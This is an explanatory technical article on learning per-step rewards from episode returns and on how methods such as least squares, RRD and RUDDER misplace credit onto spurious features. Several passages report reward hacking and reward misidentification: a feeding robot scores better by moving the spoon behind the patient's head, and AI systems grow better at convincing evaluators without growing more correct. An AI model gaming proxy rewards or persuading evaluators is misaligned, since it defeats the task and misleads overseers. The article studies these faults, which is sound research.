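# Misplaced credit when per-step rewards are learned from episode returns

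## Learning a reward for each step from one score per episode

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which decisions lead to good results. The program, called the *agent*, acts in an *environment* such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the environment is in some *state*, and the agent chooses an *action*, which changes the state. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and its total score is the *return*. In the textbook setting, the agent receives a reward after every action, the return is the sum of these rewards, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

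Many tasks do not provide a reward for each action. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must fold a pile of clothes. Anyone can check at the end whether the clothes are folded, but it is unclear how to score each movement. Language models face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem on a hard mathematics competition, and this type of training rewards only the correctness of the final answer. In one software engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and fails, dozens of sound actions afterwards receive the same penalty.

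When an episode yields only one score, developers often use *return decomposition*. They train a second model to give each step a reward, with the rewards adding up to the observed return, and the agent learns from those rewards. The second model can reward things that accompany success without causing it, and an agent that maximises the learned reward may then pursue those things at the expense of the task.

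### The credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky observed in 1961 that a single success follows a vast number of internal decisions, and that the learner has to distribute the credit among them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the credit assignment problem as estimating, from experience, the influence of an action on an outcome. It gives the example of a small maze in which the first move alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward. Every later move is optimal, because the alternatives lead to the same outcome, but none of them helps the agent reach the reward. An agent can therefore act optimally without correctly identifying which of its actions led to the reward.

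The same survey describes a trade-off between two measures of credit. Causal influence is reliable, even when the data change, but it is hard to learn from observation alone. Most algorithms instead estimate the expected return after an action, a statistical association that is easier to learn but less reliable when the data change.

Delayed reward makes even this easier quantity hard to estimate. An algorithm can judge an action by the episode's full return, but the return also depends on every other action in the episode, so the estimates vary widely. The algorithm can instead judge the action by its current estimate of how good the next state is. The final score then affects the estimates for earlier steps only through a long chain of later estimates that start out wrong, which biases them.

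Half-Cheetah, a standard test task, shows how much delaying reward can hurt learning. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation describes a two-dimensional simulated robot with nine links. The agent receives 17 numbers about the body and sets six joint torques, and the reward at each step depends mainly on the distance moved forward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps by default. In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) withheld the accumulated reward until the last step. With this delayed reward, the widely used algorithm TD3 had a return of −123 ± 50 (mean and standard deviation over five runs). The same algorithm reached 6,844 ± 918 when they instead gave it a reward for each step, computed from the scores of past episodes in which the step occurred. On a second task, a one-legged hopping robot, the return rose from 235 to 2,981.

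*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, reported about 9,637 on Half-Cheetah with the ordinary reward at every step. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different training set-ups, but the computed rewards seem to have recovered most of the performance lost to the delay. Gangwani and colleagues also tried two standard techniques for passing reward backwards faster, using another algorithm, but these did not recover the loss and scored −42 and −112. These figures show how much delayed reward affected the algorithms of 2018 to 2020, and current ones may do better.

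The agent received a score at the end of every episode but had no way to use it, so exploration was not the problem either. In Gangwani and colleagues' own method, the rewards depend on the trajectories collected so far. They warn that if those trajectories stay in one region of the environment, "deceptive" rewards could trap the agent there, though they saw no such case in their experiments.

### Spurious features and misplaced credit

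The *per-step reward* r̂(s, a) is the learned reward for taking action a in state s. Many papers call it a proxy reward. The *behaviour data* are the trajectories on which developers train the reward model, together with the policies that produced them. A *feature* is any property of a state or action that the model can use as input.

A feature is *spurious* if it correlates with the return in the behaviour data but changing it would not change the return. An *intervention* tests this by returning to the same state, setting the feature to a different value, letting the episode continue under the same policy and scoring, and comparing the average returns. Zhang uses this kind of difference to define credit for a step in language model training. If the difference is zero for every value the feature could take, the feature is spurious, however well it predicts the return.

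Suppose a laundry gives its folding robot thin shirts in the morning, when the room is bright, and heavy towels in the afternoon, when it is darker. Shirts are easier to fold, so morning episodes succeed more often, and the brightness of the room predicts the return. But lowering the blinds would not make the robot fold worse, assuming its camera copes with the dark. The correlation between brightness and return is spurious, and the time of day is a *confounder*, a common cause of both the light and the easy laundry.

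*Misplaced credit* is per-step reward that the model assigns to a spurious feature, or fails to assign to a feature that does affect the return. If a successful fold is worth 10 points, a model might assign 6 to the fold and 4 to the bright room. Its total is correct for every successful morning episode, but the 4 points for the bright room should have gone to the fold.

Zhang proves that logs can be insufficient for assigning credit without intervention. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions the agent takes, and the chosen action always works on that occasion, so every recorded episode succeeds. In one possible world, the first action always works and the second works only half the time. In another, the roles are reversed. The two worlds produce identical logs, but the credit due to the first action is +1/2 in one and −1/2 in the other. A method that has only the text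 history, the action and the outcome therefore cannot recover even the sign of the credit.

Credit can also be misplaced when no feature is irrelevant. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied several simulated tasks, including one in which a robot feeds a patient. In that task, the learned reward often used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. The spoon's position does affect the return, but because the model credited the signed difference, moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored better than feeding. Tien and colleagues use *reward misidentification* to describe a learned reward that has low test error but produces poor behaviour once an agent optimises it. Misplaced credit is a property of the reward model itself and can be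 present before anyone trains an agent.

### Three kinds of feedback for one model

Researchers learn per-step rewards from three kinds of episode-level feedback, and the evidence on misplaced credit comes from all of them. In each case the model gives a trajectory τ of n steps the score

S(τ) = r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(sₙ, aₙ).

The kinds differ in how this sum relates to what the learner observes.

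**Numerical returns.** The learner observes the sum itself, perhaps with noise, and training brings S(τ) close to it. This is the most informative of the three signals because it shows how large a success was as well as whether there was one. It does not show where in the episode the reward occurred. Suppose a model adds 5 points whenever the agent enters a certain room and subtracts 5 whenever it leaves. If no episode starts or ends in that room, every total stays the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that exact returns for all possible trajectories determine the reward function except for changes of this kind, known as potential shaping, and arbitrary rewards for transitions that can never occur. Neither affects which policies are best in that environment. However, the result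 assumes unlimited data, and a real data set contains a tiny fraction of the possible trajectories.

**Preferences between trajectories.** A person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. The usual link to the sum is the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the probability that the person prefers τ_B to τ_A is

exp S(τ_B) / (exp S(τ_A) + exp S(τ_B)).

The probability that one trajectory is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Adding 100 to every trajectory's score doesn't change these probabilities, so a comparison of two failures can look the same as a comparison of two successes.

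Human error helps here if people make mistakes at the rate the formula predicts, because the frequency of their mistakes then shows how far apart the returns of two trajectories are. Error-free labels show only which return is higher, and that is not always enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, returns of 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as returns of 0, 9 and 10, but an even gamble between 0 and 10 is better than the middle option only in the first case. Skalse and colleagues stress that the benefit of noise depends on its exact form and on seeing each pair many times. Few real preference data sets are likely to meet both conditions.

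**Outcome labels.** The learner gets one mark per episode, such as "clothes folded" or "final answer correct". Chatterji and colleagues model the chance of success as a logistic function of a weighted sum of trajectory features. When those features add up over the steps, this becomes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−S(τ))).

Unlike a preference, a label fixes the absolute level of the score, since a score of zero means a 50% chance of success. But it gives very little information about the size of extreme scores. A score of 5 means a 99.3% chance of success and a score of 10 means 99.995%, so a learner would need hundreds of episodes to tell them apart.

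In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this flatness increases regret, the total return lost relative to the best policy while learning. They divided each episode of H steps into m equal segments and gave feedback on each segment. With binary labels, the worst-case regret contains the factor exp(H·r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest possible reward for a step, and no algorithm can avoid it. If H·r_max is 10, this factor is about 148 with one label per episode and 2.7 with five. When the feedback is instead the numerical sum of each segment's rewards, the number of segments barely affects regret. The analysis assumes that rewards are linear in known features, so the exact rates may not hold for neural networks.

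The sum is an assumption in all three cases. Chatterji and colleagues point out that their success labels need not come from any underlying reward for single steps. None of the three kinds of feedback shows which step, or which feature of a step, was responsible.

### Wrong scores, wrong rewards and wrong goals

When an agent competently does the wrong thing, misplaced credit may be the cause, but two other faults produce similar behaviour. One is a wrongly specified return, where the score measures the wrong thing, so even dividing it perfectly among the steps would not help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them correct more often.

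In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right throughout training, but the policy still learns a different goal. The best-known case comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward was 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that standard training allows this when situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour are rare enough, because a policy with the wrong goal then loses so little reward that it counts as nearly optimal.

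CoinRun can illustrate all three faults. If the designer scores the agent for reaching the end wall, the return is wrong. If the designer scores it for getting the coin, but a reward model trained on the usual levels rewards closeness to the wall, the credit is misplaced. If the reward is given for the coin and the agent runs to the wall anyway, the goal has misgeneralised. The term *reward hacking* covers the first two. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as performing well on a proxy reward but poorly on the true one.

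To tell a bad reward model from a bad policy, Tien and colleagues trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored both with the learned reward. If the learned reward ranks the worse agent higher, the reward model is at fault, because that agent learned to score well on the reward it was given.

The repairs also differ. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication, spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Those repairs worked because the agent was still rewarded for reaching the coin after it moved. A fixed reward model that rewards reaching the wall would keep doing so on the new levels, and more varied practice would only train the agent to reach the wall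 more reliably.

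## How a return is divided among the steps

Two reward models can match every return in the same training data and still divide those returns among the steps very differently. The data limit which divisions fit, and the rule for dividing the return selects among them. Most methods apply their rule within the same loop, in which the agent plays some episodes, the reward model learns from the stored trajectories and their returns, and the agent trains on the learned rewards before it plays again.

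An example from the appendix of Gangwani and colleagues' paper is small enough to work by hand under each rule. An episode has two steps. The agent first chooses a₁ or a₂, both of which lead to the same second state, and there it chooses a₃ or a₄. The four possible episodes have these returns:

| First action | Return if a₃ follows | Return if a₄ follows |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 3 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 |

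The agent earns the 2 extra points only by choosing a₁ and then a₄. Suppose the behaviour data contain the four episodes equally often.

### Least squares

The most direct form of return decomposition is a regression. The inputs are stored trajectories and their returns R(τ). Training minimises the average over episodes of

(R(τ) − [r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(sₙ, aₙ)])².

The learned function gives a reward for any state and action, including ones that never occurred in the data. The method assumes that the return is a sum of separate rewards, as when a robot's score is the distance it has run.

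Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analysed this rule for environments with a limited number of states and actions. For each episode they count how often each state-action pair occurred. The return equals these counts multiplied by the unknown rewards, plus noise, so estimating the rewards is a linear regression. Many episodes with different counts can narrow the rewards down. Their estimate is

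r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀy,

where each row of D holds the counts for one episode, y holds the returns, and λ sets the strength of a small penalty on large rewards. The penalty guarantees a single solution even when the data alone would allow many.

Efroni and colleagues also proved a bound on the error that is tight only for combinations of state-action pairs whose counts vary a lot between episodes. One of their algorithms therefore gives the agent a bonus for trying policies whose value is still uncertain. None of the neural-network methods below includes this bonus, so their data may leave some of the rewards undetermined.

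In the two-step example, the best fit gives a₁ 1 point more than a₂, and a₄ 1 point more than a₃. One solution assigns 1.25 to a₁ and a₄ and 0.25 to a₂ and a₃. The predicted totals are 1.5 for a₁ and a₃, 2.5 for a₁ and a₄, 0.5 for a₂ and a₃, and 1.5 for a₂ and a₄. Each differs from the true return by half a point, because separate rewards cannot represent a bonus that requires both actions. The solution is not unique. Adding 1 point to the reward for each first action and subtracting 1 point from the reward for each second action, a form of potential shaping, leaves every total unchanged.

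*Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) uses the same squared error with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The reward for step t can depend only on what happened up to step t. This restriction matters because the usual policy update adjusts each action according to the rewards that follow it, on the assumption that an action cannot affect earlier rewards. That assumption would fail if the reward for step 3 depended on what the agent did at step 8. The Transformer still receives irrelevant features of the current step, which some other methods remove by masking parts of the input.

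With access to past steps, the model can assign a₄ a higher reward after a₁ than after a₂, and so match all four returns exactly. But it can also match them by assigning the whole return to the last step and zero to every earlier step. The agent would then still receive only a single delayed reward, as it did before the model was trained.

Liu and colleagues added a safeguard for the opposite problem, a reward model that fits badly. They apply the difference between the true return and the predicted total equally to all the actions in the episode. On average, the policy update then points in the right direction however poor the reward model is, though a bad model makes the update noisier. In a test on a simulated two-legged walker with two learning rates for the reward model, training was more robust with this correction.

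They compared their method with PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, using only the undivided return. After 5 million steps, the walker scored 3,217 with divided rewards and 266 without them. The one-legged hopper scored 1,462 with them and 437 without. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, the scores were 82,579 and 44,673, but a simple search over whole policies, which doesn't divide the return, reached about 96,000. Dividing the return with feedforward networks or LSTMs (networks with a memory that they update at each step) also beat PPO on the walker, though by less than with the Transformer. Most of the gain thus seems to come from dividing the return rather than from the type of network.

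### Uniform averaging

Gangwani and colleagues do without a regression. In their method, *Iterative Relative Credit Refinement* (IRCR), the reward for a state-action pair is the average return of the stored episodes that contain it:

r̂(s, a) = average of R(τ) over all stored τ that include (s, a).

In the example, a₁ occurs in the episodes with returns 1 and 3, so its reward is 2. a₂ occurs in two episodes with return 1, so its reward is 1. The same calculation gives a₃ a reward of 1 and a₄ a reward of 2. An agent that maximises these rewards chooses a₁ and then a₄, which is correct. But a₄ also gets a reward of 2 after a₂, where it makes no difference to the return. The formula does not distinguish an action that produced a good return from one that merely occurred in the same episode.

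These rewards do not add up to the return because every step receives the full average rather than a share of it. Gangwani and colleagues argue that only the relative size of the rewards matters for solving the task, and they rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. They call this division uniform or "non-committal" credit, a natural choice when nothing is known about which steps matter.

The rewards also depend directly on the behaviour data. The same appendix repeats the example with data in which the episode with return 3 makes up 70% of the episodes and the other three make up 10% each. The rewards become 2.75 for a₁, 1 for a₂, 1 for a₃ and 2.75 for a₄. The environment is the same, but the gap between the two second actions grows from 1 to 1.75 because a₄ now appears more often alongside a₁.

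In tasks with continuous movement, an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so the program can't average returns over repeated visits. Instead, it uses the episode's return as the reward for each stored step. The network that estimates how good each action is then does the averaging, because it gives similar estimates for similar states. This avoids training a separate reward model, but it also means that which steps share credit depends on which states the network treats as similar.

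Gangwani and colleagues show the learned rewards on a 50-by-50 grid, where the agent has to travel from one corner to the opposite one. After 15,000 episodes, the rewards gave sensible guidance along the diagonal but remained imprecise in the other two corners. The agent did not need those regions to reach its goal, so the imprecision did not hinder it.

### Randomized return decomposition

Least squares takes a lot of computation for long episodes, because the model has to compute a reward for every step before it can compare the total with a single return. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduces RRD, which instead samples K of the episode's T steps at random, adds up their learned rewards and multiplies by T/K to estimate the total. Training minimises the squared gap between this estimate and the return. RRD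 has the same inputs and output as least squares, and the same assumption that the return is approximately a sum over steps.

Sampling does more than save computation. The estimated total is right on average, but it varies with the steps that happen to be in the sample, and it varies more when the rewards are uneven. A squared error grows with such variation. Ren and colleagues proved that the RRD loss equals the least-squares loss plus the average over episodes of

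T² · V(τ) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)),

where V(τ) is the variance of the learned rewards within the episode. The extra term penalises uneven rewards. When K = T, the sample contains every step, the penalty is zero and RRD is plain least squares. When K = 1, the model has to estimate the whole return from each single step, and the best it can do is pay the average return of the episodes containing that step, divided by T. Apart from the division by T, this is uniform averaging. (The result for K = 1 assumes episodes of equal length and a sufficiently flexible model.) In the two-step example, K = 1 gives 1 for a₁ and a₄ and 0.5 for a₂ and a₃.

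A longer example shows how strong the penalty can be. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps. Half of them contain one key step and return 100, the other half return 0, and the model cannot tell the remaining steps apart. Minimising the RRD loss gives the following rewards:

| Steps sampled (K) | Reward for the key step | Reward for each ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (least squares) | 100 | 0 |
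| 64 | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With 64 steps, Ren and colleagues' setting for robot control, ordinary steps receive about 48 points in every episode, successful or not. The key step still gets the largest reward, so the ranking is correct, but the gap between it and an ordinary step shrinks from 100 points to 3.3.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless consider the penalty an advantage. They call the unpenalised problem "ill-posed" because there are far fewer returns than steps. Their store holds a million steps, which amounts to only 1,000 returns if every episode runs to its full length of 1,000 steps. Many reward functions can fit so few returns, including some that would be of little use for training a policy, and the penalty favours the smoother ones.

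To test this, they built a second version that samples steps the same way but subtracts an estimate of the penalty from the loss. They ran both versions 30 times on each of several simulated walking and running tasks in which the agent saw only the final score. The version that kept the penalty learned faster and ended with a better policy on most tasks. They suggest that the penalty rules out erratic solutions and makes training more stable.

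The choice of tasks probably matters too. In most of them the agent earns its score by moving forward, a little at every step, so a rule that spreads credit evenly is already close to correct. A task with one decisive step would be a harder test. Even on these tasks, when Ren and colleagues varied K from 1 to 128, relatively large values, which smooth credit less, generally did better.

The simulator provides the true reward for each step, so Ren and colleagues could also check which steps received the credit. In a sample of 1,000 steps, the learned reward correlated strongly with the distance moved forward in that step. On four Atari video games, with five runs each, RRD beat the other methods on three. Uniform averaging did best on the fourth, Road Runner, and they suggest that it may have benefited from not training a reward network on images.

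### Differences between predictions

The rules so far look for rewards that add up to the return. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, instead train a network to predict the final return at every point in the episode, and use the changes in its prediction as rewards. If g(t) is the predicted return after the first t steps, the reward for step t is

r̂ₜ = g(t) − g(t − 1), with g(0) = 0.

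These differences add up to the last prediction, because the earlier predictions cancel. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, RUDDER adds the difference as an extra reward at the end of the episode. The rewards in every episode therefore add up to its true return, which in theory leaves the best policies unchanged.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate the idea with a key that opens the door to a treasure room. Picking up the key makes reaching the treasure much more likely, so the predicted return jumps and the agent immediately receives a large reward. Steps towards the key raise the prediction a little and earn smaller rewards. In the ideal case, each reward equals the change in the expected return under the current policy, and the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

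In the two-step example, a perfect predictor gives a predicted return of 2 points after a₁ and 1 point after a₂, so these are the rewards for the first step. After a₁, choosing a₄ raises the prediction from 2 to 3 and earns +1, while a₃ lowers it to 1 and earns −1. After a₂, neither action changes the prediction, so both earn 0. In all four action sequences, the rewards add up to the return, and a₄ receives credit only after a₁, where it affects the return.

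The division still depends on how the agent usually acts. In the data where 70% of episodes have return 3, the agent nearly always follows a₁ with a₄, so the prediction after a₁ is already 2.75. The reward for a₄ drops from 1 to 0.25, although the bonus depends on a₄ as much as before. Once the agent reliably makes the right second choice, most of the credit moves to the first choice.

Credit can also go to events outside the agent's control. In another example from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, a business must decide whether repairing a brand of watch is profitable, and bad weather sometimes makes delivery more expensive. If the predictor recognises the weather, the extra cost appears as a negative reward when the weather turns bad, and no longer makes the value of the decision to repair harder to estimate. Here, giving credit to something the agent did not cause makes learning easier, because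 the agent cannot change the weather and so cannot pursue that reward.

Later states often contain a record of earlier events. If the final state shows that the agent holds the treasure, the predictor can estimate the return from that state alone and ignore the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. To counter it, they give the predictor the changes between consecutive states, so that later inputs do not repeat what happened before. They also train it to predict the return early. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, writes the loss as the squared error of the final prediction plus a weighted average of the squared errors after each step.

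The other difficulty is noise in the predictions. If the true expected return stays at 50 for ten steps while the network's estimate varies between 48 and 52, each change in the estimate becomes a baseless reward or penalty. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found feedforward networks prone to this because they predict the return afresh from each state. The researchers instead use an LSTM, whose prediction tends to stay the same unless something important happens and changes its memory. They still list "disturbing spurious reward signals" among the method's possible drawbacks.

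On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO gave higher final scores in 29 and lower ones in 23, with three runs per game. The benefit was clearer in games with long delays, such as Bowling. In later comparisons on robot control, Ren and colleagues found that RRD generally did better than RUDDER. They point out that predicting a distant return is hard and requires fresh data from the current policy.

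Selvakumar tested RUDDER on a version of the watch task in which one decision at the start determines a return 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, RUDDER took an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task. A method that first tests which parts of the state respond to the agent's actions, and credits only the decisions that affect them, took 1,532. The test is simple because the task has few variables and the agent sees all of them, so the result may not carry over to larger problems. *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts the idea behind RUDDER to divide the reward for a final answer among segments of a language model's reasoning.

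Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, combine differences with least squares. Their method, Diaster, works in three stages:

1. A network with a memory learns to score any stretch of an episode. Training cuts each episode in two at a random point and minimises the squared gap between the return and the sum of the two scores.
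2. The reward for a step is the score of the episode up to and including that step, minus the score up to the step before. At this stage, it depends on the whole history.
3. A second network learns the average of these differences for each state and action, which gives an ordinary per-step reward r̂(s, a).

When Lin and colleagues left out the last stage and trained the agent directly on the differences, performance fell in all four tasks they tried. But with averaging, the rewards no longer add up exactly to the return, as they do in RUDDER. They add up to it only on average, over episodes played by the current policy. The proof also averages over histories from that policy, whereas the program samples from a store that includes episodes played by older policies.

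In the two-step example, Diaster gives the same rewards as least squares. There is only one place to cut, so each half is a single step, and averaging removes the difference between a₄ after a₁ and a₄ after a₂. In longer episodes, the number of cuts matters. Lin and colleagues compared 0, 1, 5, 10, 100 and the maximum number of cuts on four control tasks. With no cuts, the network is trained only to predict the return of the whole episode, and training does not require it to divide the credit among the steps. With the maximum, every piece is a single step, so the network cannot use the order of events. Both extremes did poorly, and 1 or 5 cuts worked best. In a comparison of methods across seven tasks, with five runs each, Diaster beat RUDDER on every task and learned faster than RRD and uniform averaging on most, though those two methods did slightly better than Diaster on the standing-up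 task.

### Where each method places the credit

The table gives each method's rewards in the two-step example, with the four episodes equally common, and the assumption behind them.

| Method | Rewards in the example | Where credit is assumed to belong |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (Efroni and colleagues) | 1.25 for a₁ and a₄, 0.25 for a₂ and a₃ (one of many solutions) | On each state and action separately, regardless of what came before |
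| Least squares with a Transformer (Liu and colleagues) | Many exact solutions, including the whole return on the last step | On each step in the light of everything before it |
| Uniform averaging, IRCR (Gangwani and colleagues) | 2 for a₁ and a₄, 1 for a₂ and a₃ | Equally on every step of the episode |
| RRD (Ren and colleagues) | With K = 1, half the IRCR rewards; with K = 2, the same as least squares | On each state and action separately, but spread as evenly as the fit allows |
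| RUDDER (Arjona-Medina and colleagues) | 2 for a₁, then +1 for a₄ or −1 for a₃; 1 for a₂, then 0 for either | On the step at which the predicted return changes |
| Diaster (Lin and colleagues) | The same as least squares | On the step that changes the score of the episode so far, averaged over histories |

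## Why irrelevant features receive credit

Both choices in the two-step example can affect the return. The next example adds one that cannot. An agent may switch on a lamp and later may pick up a key. The return is 1 with the key and 0 without it, whether the lamp is on or off. The behaviour data are 100 episodes:

| | Agent picks up the key (return 1) | Agent leaves the key (return 0) |
|---|---|---|
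| Lamp on | 45 | 5 |
| Lamp off | 5 | 45 |

The lamp is a spurious feature. It matches the return in 90 of the 100 episodes, but switching it on or off would not change the return. Only the other ten episodes distinguish the lamp from the key, because in those the agent uses one without the other.

### The lamp's credit under each method

| Method | Reward for the lamp | Reward for the key |
|---|---|---|
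| Uniform averaging (IRCR) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Least squares | 0 | 1 |
| Least squares with a Transformer | Any amount | Whatever remains of the return |
| RRD, sampling 64 of 1,000 steps | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| RUDDER | +0.4 | +0.1 if the lamp is on |
| Diaster | 0 | 1 |

Uniform averaging gives the lamp 0.9 because 45 of the 50 episodes with the lamp on have a return of 1. A step that occurs in every episode gets 0.5, the average return over all episodes. The lamp gets 0.4 more than such a step and the key gets 0.5 more, so the irrelevant action receives 80% as much extra reward as the relevant one.

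Least squares gives the lamp no credit because the data include episodes that differ only in the lamp. In the 50 episodes with the key, the return is 1 whether the lamp is on or off, and in the 50 without it the return is always 0. Only a weight of 0 for the lamp and 1 for the key fits all 100 returns exactly. Diaster gives the same answer if the lamp and the key are the only two steps. For a Transformer with access to earlier steps, the returns do not determine the lamp's reward. The model can give the lamp any reward and correct for it at the later step, where its input still includes the lamp, so the totals still match the returns.

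The RRD figures assume that the model cannot distinguish the remaining steps, which each receive 0.0005. Measured above that baseline, the lamp receives 79% as much credit as the key, nearly the same share as under uniform averaging, although least squares gave it none on the same data. The difference comes from RRD's penalty on uneven rewards. Two moderate rewards on steps that usually occur together incur a smaller penalty than one large reward, so the model divides the credit between them. The lamp's share is still 68% when RRD samples 500 of the 1,000 steps, and it reaches zero only when the sample contains all of them. More episodes in the same proportions would not change these figures. Ren and colleagues found the penalty helpful in robot tasks where most steps earn some reward, but here it gives the lamp credit that belongs to the key.

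RUDDER rewards changes in the predicted return. Before the agent acts, the best prediction is 0.5. (RUDDER adds this starting value to the first reward, and the table leaves it out.) Switching on the lamp raises the prediction to 0.9, so the lamp receives +0.4. Picking up the key then raises it to 1, so the key receives only +0.1. In a typical successful episode, the lamp therefore gets four times as much credit as the key. If the agent leaves the key behind after switching on the lamp, it receives −0.9, which keeps the total correct and can cancel the gain from the lamp. Credit also depends on the order of events, so if the agent had reached the key before the lamp, the key would have received +0.5 and the lamp nothing.

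### Skill as a common cause

A mix of skilled and unskilled policies could explain why the lamp and the key are correlated. Suppose that half the episodes come from a skilled policy that switches on the lamp and picks up the key independently, each in about 95% of episodes. The other half come from an unskilled policy that does each in about 5%, also independently. On average, the combined episodes produce exactly the numbers in the first table. Skill confounds the relationship between the lamp and the return. With or without the lamp, the average return is about 0.95 in the skilled policy's episodes and about 0.05 in the unskilled policy's.

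Return decomposition tends to create such mixtures because the reward model usually learns from stored episodes that the agent played at different stages of training. As the agent improves, it picks up useful and useless habits together, so both correlate with the return. *Causal confusion* is a model's reliance on spurious correlations in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the same fault in a learned reward *reward confusion*.

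The mixture also explains RUDDER's large reward for the lamp. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assumed one fixed policy when they proved their result about ideal rewards. If only the skilled policy had played, the predicted return would have been 0.95 from the start and the lamp would not have changed it. In the mixed data, the prediction rises when the lamp is lit only because a lit lamp is evidence that the skilled policy is playing. Selvakumar accordingly describes RUDDER's division of the return as a learned statistical solution that approximates causal structure without identifying it directly.

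The same 100 episodes could also have come from a single policy that has trouble finding the key in the dark. It picks up the key in 90% of episodes with the lamp on and in 10% with the lamp off. Switching on the lamp then raises the average return from 0.1 to 0.9, as long as the agent keeps following that policy. By the intervention test, the lamp deserves credit, and RUDDER's +0.4 is right. The lamp would stop deserving credit once the agent learned to find the key in the dark. Because both explanations fit the episodes, telling them apart requires an intervention on the lamp.

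Least squares gives the lamp zero credit in both stories because it measures what the lamp adds to the prediction of the return after accounting for the key. This prevents the confounder from giving the lamp credit, but only if the data record the key accurately.

### When the true cause is missing or hard to measure

If the robot's camera cannot see the key, least squares can fit only a constant and a weight for the lamp. The best fit is a constant of 0.1 and a lamp weight of 0.8, which predicts 0.9 with the lamp on and 0.1 with it off. Outcome labels lead to the same mistake. A logistic model of success with the lamp as its only input gives the lamp a weight of about 4.4, which raises the predicted chance of success from 10% with the lamp off to 90% with it on.

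Irrelevant features also receive credit when the key is visible but its sensor is unreliable. The table shows this for a sensor that misreports the key at random in some fraction of episodes.

| Episodes in which the sensor is wrong | Weight for the lamp | Weight for the sensor's report of the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
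| 50% (no information) | 0.80 | 0 |

At an error rate of 10%, the sensor and the lamp match the return equally often, and least squares weights them equally. These weights give the best linear prediction of the return, so a test on similar episodes would not reveal the misplaced credit.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates this for a reward model that scores written responses. A hidden variable, the user's engagement, made responses both better and longer. The simulated person's preference depended only on quality, and the reward model's inputs were the response's length and a noisy measure of its quality. Least squares gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero. Over 100 repetitions, every estimate was far from zero. The size of the weight depends on the units, so it is not comparable with the lamp's. With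 an exact measure of quality, least squares would have given length a weight near zero, even with engagement hidden. If engagement had not linked length to quality, the noise would have reduced the weight on quality without shifting any weight to length.

Collecting more data does not remove this kind of error. In another of Fokoué's simulations, a regression that left out a confounder overestimated an effect of 0.5 by about 0.31, and the error was the same with 100 observations as with 1,600. In 200 repetitions at each sample size, the 95% confidence interval never contained the true value.

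In a third simulation, a classifier could use an object's shape, which was an informative but imperfect cause of the label, and its colour, which was a spurious feature. Shape alone allowed about 85% accuracy. When colour matched the label in 98% of the training examples, it was a better predictor than shape, and the classifier relied on it and reached almost 99% accuracy in training. Its accuracy fell to 14% when Fokoué reversed the association between colour and label.

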